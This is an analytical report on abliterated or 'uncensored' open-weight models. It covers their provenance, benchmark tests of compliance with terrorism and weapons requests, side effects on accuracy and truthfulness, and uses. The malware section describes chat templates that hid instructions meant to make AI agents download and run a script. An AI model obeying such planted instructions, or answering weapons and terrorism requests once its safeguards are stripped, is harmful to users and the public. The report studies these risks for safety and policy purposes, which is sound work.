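Over the whole period 10a Labs studied, 57% of altered models came from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones. Another 1% came from other countries, and the company could not identify the rest. Mistral's models are the most common base after Llama, Qwen and Gemma, at about 9%.

Models built on Chinese base models have made up around half of new uploads since the second quarter of 2025, up from 1% in early 2024. 10a Labs thinks this reflects which models are available, not which ones producers prefer, and supports its view by comparing some of the leading producers. One took 61% of its base models from Chinese families, but two others chose Western models 83% and 69% of the time.

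Three producers are too few to draw a conclusion from, and redistributors copy most from the one that favors Chinese models. Because the quarterly figures include copies, its preferences could have inflated the Chinese share, but the effect seems small. If copies of its work have the same mix of Chinese and Western models as its originals, leaving out everything derived from this producer would lower the Chinese share for the whole period from 38% to about 34%.

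A better test would compare uncensored models with other adapted models shared on Hugging Face. If Chinese models make up about half of those too, a special preference for them isn't needed to explain their share of uncensored models. 10a Labs did not publish this comparison, but its reading is still the most natural one. Qwen comes in many sizes, including small ones that suit home computers, and an altered model is more useful if the original was good. If the reading is correct, a developer that stopped publishing its weights would mostly shift this activity to a competitor's models.

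### How soon altered versions appear

Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular open-weight models appear online less than three days after release, according to CBS News. CBS does not say how many releases the group checked, or whether three days is an average or an upper limit. The figure applies only to popular models. Abliterated versions of less popular models may take much longer to appear, and for some models nobody may ever make one.

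Someone can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version within about a day of its release, as happened with an Alibaba model in the summer of 2026. The group's researchers ran one of the altered builds on a laptop, and it answered dangerous requests.

This leaves a developer little time to correct a mistake. If outside experts discover a dangerous ability a week after release, modified copies will already be circulating.

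People who rush to download an altered version of a new release also take a risk, because they have little time to find out who made it.

### Malware in uncensored models

Someone who downloads a repackaged copy has to trust the person who altered the model and the person who compressed it, usually without knowing either. In November 2026, two accounts on Hugging Face took advantage of this trust.

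*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. The scan found five malicious models, all advertised as uncensored by their uploaders. Two contained a trojan, a concealed program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. The other three instead contained hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent download and run a script.

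Both attacks used the chat template, a small program inside the model file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template can insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. In the two models with the trojan, it added an instruction to begin every answer with a line of computer code. If a user copied and ran that line, it would release the trojan from the end of the model file, a part that ordinary software ignores. The models otherwise behaved normally.

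Loading one of these files does not infect a computer, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The user has to run the code or, with the other three models, an agent has to obey the hidden instruction and have permission to carry it out. Removing a model's refusals may make it more likely to obey such an instruction. Once active, the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Düzgün could not recover the script meant for agents, so what it did is unknown.

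The attackers seem to have understood how people find these models. The account behind the trojan had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that users were expecting, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). These were presumably meant to catch people who searched for the models on release. The account's most successful upload, with 1,488 downloads, had a well-known producer's name in its title, as genuine repackaged copies often do. The templates were harmless when the files first appeared, and the attackers added the instruction days later. A check on the day of upload would have missed it, although the trojan was already inside.

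ThreatRoundup reported that automatic virus scans raised no alert on the live files. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reported that the site scans only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, and many compressed language models are larger than that.

黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by November 27, and 2,807 times before Hugging Face took them down two days later. The number of victims is unknown, because many people who downloaded a file may never have run the code. The title of Düzgün's article refers to the downloads as "victims", though the text corrects this.

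KIberblick independently confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. It also found a model on Ollama whose digital fingerprint exactly matched one of the malicious files. That copy was still available and had been downloaded 173 times. Malicious models, like other uncensored models, can therefore remain available after the original repositories are disabled.

Based on Tech Against Terrorism's figure of 29,000, uncensored models make up only about 1% of the repositories on Hugging Face, so both attackers are unlikely to have chosen the label by chance. The label is good bait because the original developer will not offer an uncensored version, so users expect to get one from an account they don't recognize. Other bait works too. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how attackers hid password-stealing software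 in a fake copy of OpenAI's privacy tool in May 2026. Researchers linked six other repositories to that campaign, and only one had "uncensored" in its name.

Five malicious models among 29,000 is about one in 6,000, a small risk for someone who downloads a single model. The true number may be higher, because Düzgün's scan looked for code and instructions hidden in model files and may have missed malware that arrives in a separate script, as the malware in May did.

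## What modified models answer when tested

Several researchers have tested altered models with harmful requests. The models answered most of the requests in every test and nearly all of them in some. It is much less clear whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone.

### The tests

Alice altered six models itself with Heretic and sent each one the same 110 requests before and after the change. The requests covered biological weapons, chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card details) and violent extremism. Orr reported that the originals consistently refused, while the altered versions answered 96 to 100% of the requests. Nvidia's Nemotron refused every request before it was altered and none afterward.

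Orr concluded that strong safety training does not help a model resist abliteration. Six models are too few to establish that, and the test didn't measure whether the better-trained models were harder to alter or lost more ability when altered. But the Nemotron result shows that a perfect record of refusing doesn't protect a model from abliteration.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 models that other people had altered, along with five intact models for comparison. An AI model, DeepSeek R1, drafted the requests, and he edited them. They dealt with election disinformation, violent or illegal acts, harmful misinformation, harassment and ways around safeguards. On average, the altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the intact ones with 18.8%.

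Compliance varied widely within both groups. Among the altered models, the standard deviation was 16.2 percentage points, so some fell far short of answering everything. Among the unaltered models, one from DeepSeek complied with 41% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 13%. Size made no consistent difference. An altered model with about 14 billion weights ranked fourth, ahead of many larger ones.

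The five intact models can't include the originals of all 20 altered ones, which come from many families, so the choice of models may explain part of the 55-point difference between the averages. But the difference is far too large for that to be the main explanation.

Tech Against Terrorism has tested altered models twice. For a pilot published in July 2026, it put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, or about 92 each if it divided them evenly. Every request was a single question in English with no follow-up. Two of the models were altered versions that other people had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Because the pilot included only two altered models, it adds little to Alice's result beyond coming from an organization that doesn't sell protections.

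The second edition, in October, was much larger. The group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Each model received 627 requests. These were about 200 questions in three versions, as Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* explains. In one version the user claimed to be a terrorist, in another the request was part of a covert operation, and in the third the user claimed to be a safety researcher.

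The group scored each model out of 100 for how consistently it refused, giving more weight to more serious subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. All 13 altered models failed, The National reported.

The failure of all 13 altered models is less striking given that 81 of the 134 ranked models failed too. Still, if altered models failed only as often as the rest, all 13 would fail by chance about once in 700 tries. The scores are more informative. CBS News reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 after. Because the scores are weighted, a 3 doesn't mean the model complied with 97% of requests, but it could hardly score so low without answering most of the requests on the most serious subjects.

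CBS also described two versions of Falcon3-7B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The intact version scored 99 and refused to help disguise a terrorist group's fundraising as charity. The altered version listed 12 tactics.

### Why the rates differ

| Test | Altered models | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, September 2025 | 20, altered by various people | Illegal acts, disinformation, harassment and other subjects | 74.1% compliance on average |
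| Orr, April 2026 | 6, altered by Alice with Heretic | 110 in six categories | 96–100% compliance |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 2, altered by others | About 92 each, on terrorism | 89% and 100% compliance |
| The National on Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | 13 | 627 each, on terrorism | All failed |

Sokhansanj's 74.1% is the outlier, probably mainly because of the models he tested. Alice altered all of its models with one program. Sokhansanj's came from many uploaders whose methods and skill varied, and he finished his study before Heretic came out. The large spread among his models also suggests that some uploaders had altered them badly. If so, his figure better reflects what someone would have downloaded in 2025, while Alice's better reflects what a person can make now.

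The choice of requests also explains some of the difference. Sokhansanj included subjects on which unmodified models already answer fairly often, such as group differences and matters that are sensitive under Chinese law. Altering the models had much less effect on some of these. Compliance rose by only 20 percentage points for requests about social stability in China, compared with 80 points for requests about commercial fraud there. Bias-related requests showed the smallest increase of any type, and he suggests that people who alter models don't prioritize them.

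His requests for harmful instructions are the closest to Alice's. Compliance with them rose from almost nothing to over 75%, still about 20 points below Alice's lowest result, so the subject matter alone can't explain the gap.

The wording of a request also affects whether a model answers, but mostly for unmodified models. Many of Alice's requests stated a criminal purpose outright, and those are the easiest to recognize and refuse. The National reported that in Tech Against Terrorism's October test, a user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable reply in just under 2% of cases, while one who claimed to be a safety researcher got one in 16.9%. With subtler requests, the original models would have answered more often and the altered versions would presumably have answered just as freely, so the contrast between them would have been smaller.

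The results also depend on what counts as an answer. Orr's summary of the test doesn't include how Alice decided this. Sokhansanj used an AI model to score each reply and checked some of the scores himself. He counted vague replies as compliance, which raises the compliance rate, and nonsense and error messages as refusals, which lowers it. The second rule affects altered models more, because they produced more errors than intact ones. He interprets nonsense as a sign that safety training still has some effect. In an altered model, it could equally be damage from the alteration, but the user gets no help in either case.

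Another difficulty is what Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance, in which a model opens with a refusal or a warning and then supplies the content anyway. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases would count such a reply as safe. This could make an unmodified model look safer than it is and exaggerate the effect of modifying it.

All four tests used harmful requests, so they don't show how many legitimate requests the original models also refused. Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, made this point when he told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) studies requests it considers legitimate, arguing that soldiers need to ask about violence and terrorist tactics to do their jobs. It reports how often 31 public models refused three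 sets of military questions written for the study, and tests whether abliterating a military model would stop the refusals. Because the paper counts compliance as success, the same edit to a model's weights would score well on its test and very badly on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark.

### Whether the answers are correct

Most of these tests count a confident, detailed but wrong answer as full compliance. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its October benchmark records only whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. Sokhansanj likewise gave the highest score to direct, detailed replies, whether or not they were accurate.

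Checking accuracy is difficult and sometimes dangerous because someone has to find an expert in the subject or try the instructions out, and nobody can responsibly try out instructions for a nerve agent. The July pilot did include an accuracy review of answers on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Adam Hadley, the founder and executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, wrote that nine of the 27 models gave accurate and usable technical content on these subjects. He didn't say whether the two altered models were among the nine.

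Computer code is easier to check, because it either works or it doesn't. A published security fix can reveal the flaw to anyone who studies it before users have received the update. A report from October listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The model tested was unaltered, but an altered version should have roughly the same programming skill, so there is good reason to think that at least some of the malware it wrote would work.

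In the sciences, the best evidence concerns the most capable models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that models first matched experts with doctorates on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since exceeded them by up to 60%. A strong open-weight model with its refusals removed would probably answer many such questions correctly.

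The same can't be assumed of the altered models people have tested, many of which are small. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and fits on a laptop. It can probably state widely published facts correctly, such as the toxicity of a common poison, but it is more likely to make mistakes in a long technical procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the result or injure the person following it. Alteration may also make a model less accurate. Nobody has published a compliance rate for altered models that counts only correct answers, and such a rate would be lower than 96 to 100%.

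### The comparison with web searches

Even a correct answer gives no uplift if the user could have found it just as easily elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for this in the July pilot by measuring what each reply added beyond an ordinary web search, as The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes.

Hadley said that for each request, the group had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and compile what a competent person could have found in public sources in a similar amount of time. The group then graded the difference between these findings and the model's reply. By this measure, around a third of the replies (32%, according to DW) gave usable uplift.

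This result covers all 27 models, only two of which were altered. If each model received the same number of requests, those two produced about 7% of the replies. Even if every one of their replies counted as uplift, the other 25 models would still have given uplift in about 27% of theirs. The figure is therefore mainly evidence that ordinary safeguards are weak, and it can't be used as an uplift rate for uncensored models.

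A rough estimate of how often altered models gave uplift requires a bold assumption, that their answers were as useful as those of the other models in the pilot. Across the pilot, 57% of replies were full refusals. If 32% gave uplift, then about three quarters of the replies that weren't full refusals gave uplift. On that assumption, the altered models gave uplift on somewhere between two thirds and three quarters of the requests. If their answers were less useful than the average model's, the true figure was lower.

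The method is a clear improvement on counting refusals, but it depends on how good the searches were, because a poor search makes any model look helpful. It also compares two pieces of text and doesn't measure what a person manages to do with them, which is what ultimately matters.

A human uplift study measures that more directly, by giving people a task and comparing those who have a model's help with those who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, applies this method to hacking. It recommends that governments require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. None of the tests of altered models described above involved people attempting a task.

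### The objection that the information is already public

Many people object that a determined person could get the same material from a search engine. This is a fair criticism of the compliance tests, because Alice and Sokhansanj did not exclude answers that repeat what is in a library book, and neither did Tech Against Terrorism when it calculated compliance.

Hadley first cites the web-search comparison, in which 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. He also argues that the objection rests on a mistaken assumption that a single decisive paragraph enables someone to build a weapon. He thinks the danger lies more in a long series of small contributions. A model can gather scattered material, correct a misunderstanding and answer the next question. It can also treat a person's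 plans as serious when nobody else does, which he considers especially dangerous for people who are radicalizing themselves alone.

Klempner (2026) makes a similar argument when discussing Alice's testing in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*. He accepts that much of the information is already online but thinks models make it easier to act on. He believes a lack of ability has prevented more mass-casualty attacks than a lack of motivation has, because anyone can want to cause mass harm but planning and carrying out an attack takes knowledge.

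This account of how models differ from search engines is convincing, but there is much less evidence that the difference matters for violence. The pilot consisted of single questions, so it couldn't measure the gradual effect that worries Hadley most. In October, some altered models began their replies by praising the user's plan, according to CBS News. That is the kind of encouragement he means, but nobody has shown that it changes what people do.

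Skeptics in terrorism research make a broader argument that would hold even if the models' answers were new and correct. They accept that AI speeds up writing propaganda and researching targets, but see little evidence that it lets terrorists do anything they couldn't do before. Chemical and biological weapons are rare mostly because they are hard to produce and use, and text supplies only part of the skill required. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. The skeptics also point out that terrorists tend to choose cheap, simple and reliable tools, and that models still produce false information.

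Hadley agrees with most of this but argues that, by the skeptics' own criteria, an altered model on a private computer is close to an ideal tool for terrorists. It is cheap, easy to get and simple to use, and no company can watch what its user does or cut off access.

That is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but the skeptics mainly doubt that adoption would make much difference. Their point about practical skill still holds for chemical and biological weapons. It is weaker for things like phishing messages, malware and propaganda leaflets, where the text or code is itself the finished product. In those cases, a high compliance rate comes much closer to measuring real help.

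### How capable the models are

Removing refusals adds no ability, so the original model's capability limits the harm an altered version can do. A small model with a compliance rate of 100% may be less dangerous than a far stronger one that refuses half the time. The drop from 97 to 3 for Llama 3.1 8B shows that refusals can disappear almost completely, but that is a laptop-sized model from 2024, far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

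*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other estimates from 2026 are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on it by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months. In September, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, put the gap at around 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models and has an interest in a small gap, but its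 figure is very close to Epoch AI's.

The gap of 6 to 12 months that the FT gave in May therefore looks too long for the leading open-weight models, at least on these measures. It may be more accurate on private tests, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. One possible reason is that questions from public tests end up in training data, which raises a model's score without making it more capable.

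Removing a new model's refusals now adds almost no delay. The average wait for an abliterated version fell from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three in 2026, according to Enter.co's account of the October report.

Hardware makes a much bigger difference. The estimates of about four months describe the largest open-weight models, which few people can run themselves. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more specialized chips for it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index. The best one that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics card was 23 points below. Most of the uncensored models that people download belong in the single-card group or lower.

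So a person working alone at home is likely to have a model that answers nearly everything but is much less capable than the best models. Hadley sees a model's size as a practical obstacle, not a protection, because anyone with enough money can run a large altered model and sell access to it. A start-up has been selling access to altered models since September.

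## What else changes when refusals are removed

Abliteration has a reputation for removing refusals and changing nothing else (Fafuła, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, 2026), and on tests of general knowledge it mostly deserves it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim abliterated six models and tested them before and after on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. One model's score rose from 65.7% to 66.2%. The largest change among the six was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6%. The test had 1,000 questions, so that is 21 fewer correct answers, and chance may explain some of the difference.

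MMLU mainly tests whether a model has kept its stored knowledge, according to *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025). The model answers with a single letter, so the score doesn't measure its tone, judgment or ability to reason at length without a mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues found a large change of this kind in the same six models. They manipulated each model into giving harmful answers it would normally refuse to give, then asked whether it had meant to. Before the edit, the models were less likely to say they had meant to give these answers than answers they had given freely, by up to 74 percentage points. After the edit, the difference was close to zero in all six. Random edits to the weights also narrowed the difference in several models, so removing refusals may not be the only way to cause this damage.

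### Harder tests

In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) applied Heretic to Llama 3.3 70B to get a model that would translate and summarize Swiss rulings on violent and sexual crimes without refusing. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.7 points, and its translation quality, graded by three AI models on a five-point scale, fell by less than 0.1. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell from 71.5 to 64.4.

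*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* reports much larger losses for a public version of Google's Gemma 3 12B made with Heretic. Its scores on general tests fell by an average of 12.3%, and its score on a set of very hard science questions fell by 27.8%. Both drops are percentages of the original score, so a model that scored 40 on the science questions before would score about 29 after.

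Nguyen and colleagues also included Gemma 3 12B among their six models, and its MMLU score hardly changed. The altered version in the military study lost 17.7%, but it was edited differently and tested on a harder form of the exam. A good MMLU score for one altered model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both were made from the same original.

The loss also depends on how thoroughly someone removes the refusals. EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the military study, made 24 versions of its own model with different degrees of abliteration. One version answered about 70% of the test queries written by US Army veterans and lost 2% on other military tasks, while another answered 93% and lost 14%. EdgeRunner sells military AI and argues that developers should build such models without refusals from the start, so it benefits if abliteration looks damaging. But the losses grew fairly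 steadily across the 24 versions, which is hard to explain by a selective choice of examples.

The altered Gemma lost 18.2% on school mathematics problems, but EdgeRunner's model kept its score at every degree of abliteration. Multi-step arithmetic ought to be especially vulnerable, because a small early error can make every later step wrong. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, fell in Llama, in Gemma and in nearly all of EdgeRunner's versions, by up to 21.8%.

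### Fafuła's stock-market experiment

Aleksander Fafuła, an independent researcher, tested whether abliteration changes how a model makes decisions unrelated to harmful requests. He runs a simulated investment fund in which AI models discuss companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. For 60 companies over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026, he saved the analysts' briefs and the debates that the fund's models produced. He then gave this material to four other models: Google's Gemma 4 26B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each.

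Each model had to bet on whether a stock would rise or fall, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and write one sentence against its own decision. Fafuła repeated every question five times, which gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
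| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The original models never refused the task, and both versions of each model made every decision from identical material. The difference in their averages must therefore come from the change to the weights, rather than from the altered models answering questions that the originals skipped.

A rising market can't explain the result either, since both versions were reading about the same market. The altered models were also more optimistic than their originals in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. They still seemed able to follow instructions. Qwen did equally well on those checks before and after its refusals were removed, and Gemma did only slightly worse afterward.

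Fafuła argues that the altered models were not simply speaking more freely, because then both should have become more confident. This argument is weaker than the rest. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%. Safety training could also make a model generally cautious, even on tasks it never refuses, and abliteration could remove some of that caution. Losing it would still be a side effect, but a less arbitrary one than Fafuła suggests.

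The doubts the models expressed were a poor guide to their choices. When Fafuła repeated a question, each of the four models made the same choice 91 to 95% of the time, whatever confidence it stated. The extra optimism did not come with any skill. On the largest companies, the altered Gemma gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell.

The increase in optimism is the best supported of these findings because Fafuła predicted it in writing before the experiment. He also predicted that altered models would state very low confidence less often, but that prediction failed because hardly any model ever stated very low confidence. The result on doubt words is exploratory because he chose the list of words only after the run, and he made no prediction about the length of the self-criticism.

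The same person made both altered models, using a procedure that is not fully public, so another person's versions might behave differently. Fafuła tested only one task, in Polish, in which the model played the research director of a fund. He also did not compare abliteration with a random edit of similar size, and given what Nguyen and colleagues found, almost any change to the weights might produce some of the shift.

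Fafuła also found that an altered model can differ from its original for reasons unrelated to abliteration. An outdated chat template in the altered Gemma's files garbled his instructions, so he had to discard that model's first run. An earlier pilot misled him because its two models were compressed differently. Most people who run uncensored models at home use compressed copies, so they may see changes that his experiment was designed to exclude.

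### Agreement and encouragement

Fafuła suggests that the optimism may be part of a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found such a tendency in an abliterated version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. When Ko asked, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, whether Taiwan is a country, the probability of a yes was 22% for the original model and 51% for the altered one. But the probability of a yes also rose, from 42% to 60%, when Ko asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

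Ko thinks refusal may partly consist of a tendency to say no. This could also help explain the lower TruthfulQA scores, since correct answers on that test often contradict popular beliefs. Neither study of those scores tested this explanation.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the research consortium NCITE, said in the NPR report carried by WXXI News that some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" and will call a plan to build a bomb a great idea. He fears the effect on someone with no other social contact.

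Hunter didn't say how often this happens or how the altered models compare with the originals. Many chatbots respond warmly to ordinary requests, and an altered one may treat a request about a bomb like any other. The encouragement could be dangerous either way. To test whether abliteration makes a model more enthusiastic, you would have to compare its tone with the original's on requests that both answer.

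### Refusals that remain

A model labeled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. The version of EdgeRunner's model that lost 2% on military tasks still refused 29% of the veterans' queries. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that altered versions of newer models often keep more refusals than altered versions of their predecessors, though not in every model family.

How much a model still refuses also depends on the purpose of the alteration. Wuhrmann and colleagues' version of Llama stopped refusing to work on court rulings, and it answered 55.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test. A version of the same model published by someone else answered 82.5%. The court version still added warnings to 5.1% of its translations and summaries, down from 7.9%.

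### Missing knowledge

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that a model's abilities come from the text it was trained on. Abliteration therefore can't supply knowledge that this text lacked. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines whether gaps in a model's knowledge last when developers create them on purpose. These gaps may be incomplete, because unwanted material often turns up in otherwise harmless documents.

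A refusal can hide that a model doesn't know the answer. One of EdgeRunner's test sets consists of 1,047 military queries written by an AI model. Many have no answer, because they contain invented terms or leave out essential details, such as which aircraft carrier the user means. EdgeRunner's original model refused 95% of these queries. The abliterated version answered 76% and almost never declined for lack of information. Some of its answers were presumably made up, and a user who assumed the model knew the answer because it didn't refuse would have had no warning.

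### Political leanings

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where regulations require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values". A user in Taiwan might install an uncensored version to avoid Beijing's view of the island. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at National Taiwan University, tested whether that works with a recent version of Alibaba's Qwen.

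The original Qwen refused 23 of the 27 times it was asked about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The abliterated version never refused, but in some answers it still used the Chinese government's names for the events as its own. It also continued to affirm that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 77% in traditional characters, 98% in the simplified characters used on the mainland and 80% in English.

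Abliteration weakened the leaning but left much of the official messaging in place. Ko scored the models' responses to opposing statements on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (the position of Taiwan's government). Qwen's scores rose by between 0.21 and 0.34. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared in 115 of 243 longer answers, down from 166.

Ko's explanation is that a model learns to refuse as a distinct behavior but absorbs a political position from many passages of text. The results for Nemotron, made by the American company Nvidia, support this. The original model refused only once in 243 answers, yet its probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 91% in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. Abliteration left the average gap between the two scripts almost unchanged.

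Ko then examined a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents. Among those that mentioned Taiwan, documents in simplified characters were 3.7 times as likely to contain terms typical of Beijing's position. The sample is not the training data of either model, so this result makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

The study covers only two pairs of models, all heavily compressed, and Ko has a political stake in the subject. The scoring uses the constitution of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) as its standard, which Ko acknowledges is not neutral. But the main finding doesn't depend on that standard, because the answers themselves show that the altered Qwen still affirmed Beijing's claim.

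A short instruction had a much larger effect than abliteration. When Ko began each conversation with four sentences stating Taiwan's position, the altered Qwen scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A pro-Beijing instruction would presumably work too, but Ko did not test one.

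## Who uses uncensored models, and for what

No one knows precisely how people use uncensored models. Someone who runs a model at home sends no requests to a company, so the only record is on their own computer. Researchers have to rely on what people do in public, such as how they label the models they upload, which applications they build and what they post on forums. This is decent evidence of what people want from the models but poor evidence of how often they do harm with them.

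The lack of records also makes closed models look worse by comparison. When someone misuses ChatGPT or Claude, the developer may notice and report it. Misuse of a private model may be discovered only if the police seize the computer or the user boasts. Prosecutions that mention an AI model also reflect conduct from months or years earlier, as Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Heretic is only about a year old, so few cases involving models made with it could have reached a court yet.

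Paid services could keep records, but some choose not to. Abliteration.ai, a start-up that began selling access to altered models in September, advertises in *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* that it does not keep customers' requests or the answers. In *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, it also promises to investigate abuse and suspend accounts that break its terms. It could do so without stored requests by screening them as they arrive or acting on complaints, but anyone who investigated a customer later might find little to examine.

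### What people build with them

The broadest evidence comes from the makers' own labels. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues sorted the labels on their 11,598 models into ten purposes, and a model could have several. About 44% of the models offered uncensored content in general. Sexual role-play came next at 30%, while offensive cybersecurity was under 4% and hateful speech was 2%. These figures include copies, and they describe what makers offer rather than what users do, since a person can seek help with fraud from a model that isn't labeled for it.

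Applications are closer to actual use, because programmers usually build them with a task in mind. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group.

The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks. 10a Labs counted an application as malicious if its purpose was hacking, fraud or writing malware, but also if it produced content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could cover a great deal. The company found 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 applications for sexual role-play or stories. Even if all 358 were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 applications counted as malicious must be chatbots or other general programs. An AI model classified the applications, and no person checked the results.

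10a Labs also seems to have had no category for harmless applications. It reasons that anyone who builds on an uncensored model has chosen to do without safeguards. That is true, but it means that a program that summarizes documents counts as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues had earlier found a much lower share of malicious applications. Two security professionals examined 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them, or 6%, to be malicious. The study classed all 14 as sexual role-play or storytelling, though one imitates Adolf Hitler. Lin and colleagues searched only for the names of known models, while 10a Labs also searched for particular kinds of application, which probably turned up more hacking tools. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for uncensored models in general.

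Few of the GitHub applications seem to be popular. Together they had just over 11,600 bookmarks, an average of about seven each, and 109 applications built on one producer's models accounted for more than a third of the bookmarks. One person had published both a hacking assistant, with 201 bookmarks, and a malware generator, with 25. These numbers don't suggest a mass market, although people can use a program without bookmarking it, and criminals have good reason not to bookmark one.

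Lin and colleagues collected 853 web services that advertised uncensored AI, narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text, and confirmed that 52 of those ran on uncensored models.

| Purpose | GitHub applications (10a Labs) | Web services (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 37% | 15 of 52 |
| Cybersecurity, hacking or malicious code | 16% | 10 of 52 |
| Document processing | 16% | Not a category |
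| Sexual role-play | 5% | 37 of 52 |
| Sexual stories | 1% | 8 of 52 |

A web service could serve more than one purpose, so the last column adds up to more than 52. The column also overstates the share of sexual role-play, because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only sexual chatbots, and the researchers collected everything on them. But sexual role-play was also the most common specific purpose among the makers' labels, which don't have this bias.

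About 71% of the 52 services charged for access. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and sold memberships at $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts whose users said they had paid, a number they treat as a minimum. The more expensive memberships included stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so some customers were apparently willing to pay extra for a closed model. The service has also carried role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. It banned them and had begun to remove them, but some users got around the ban.

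### Recorded misuse

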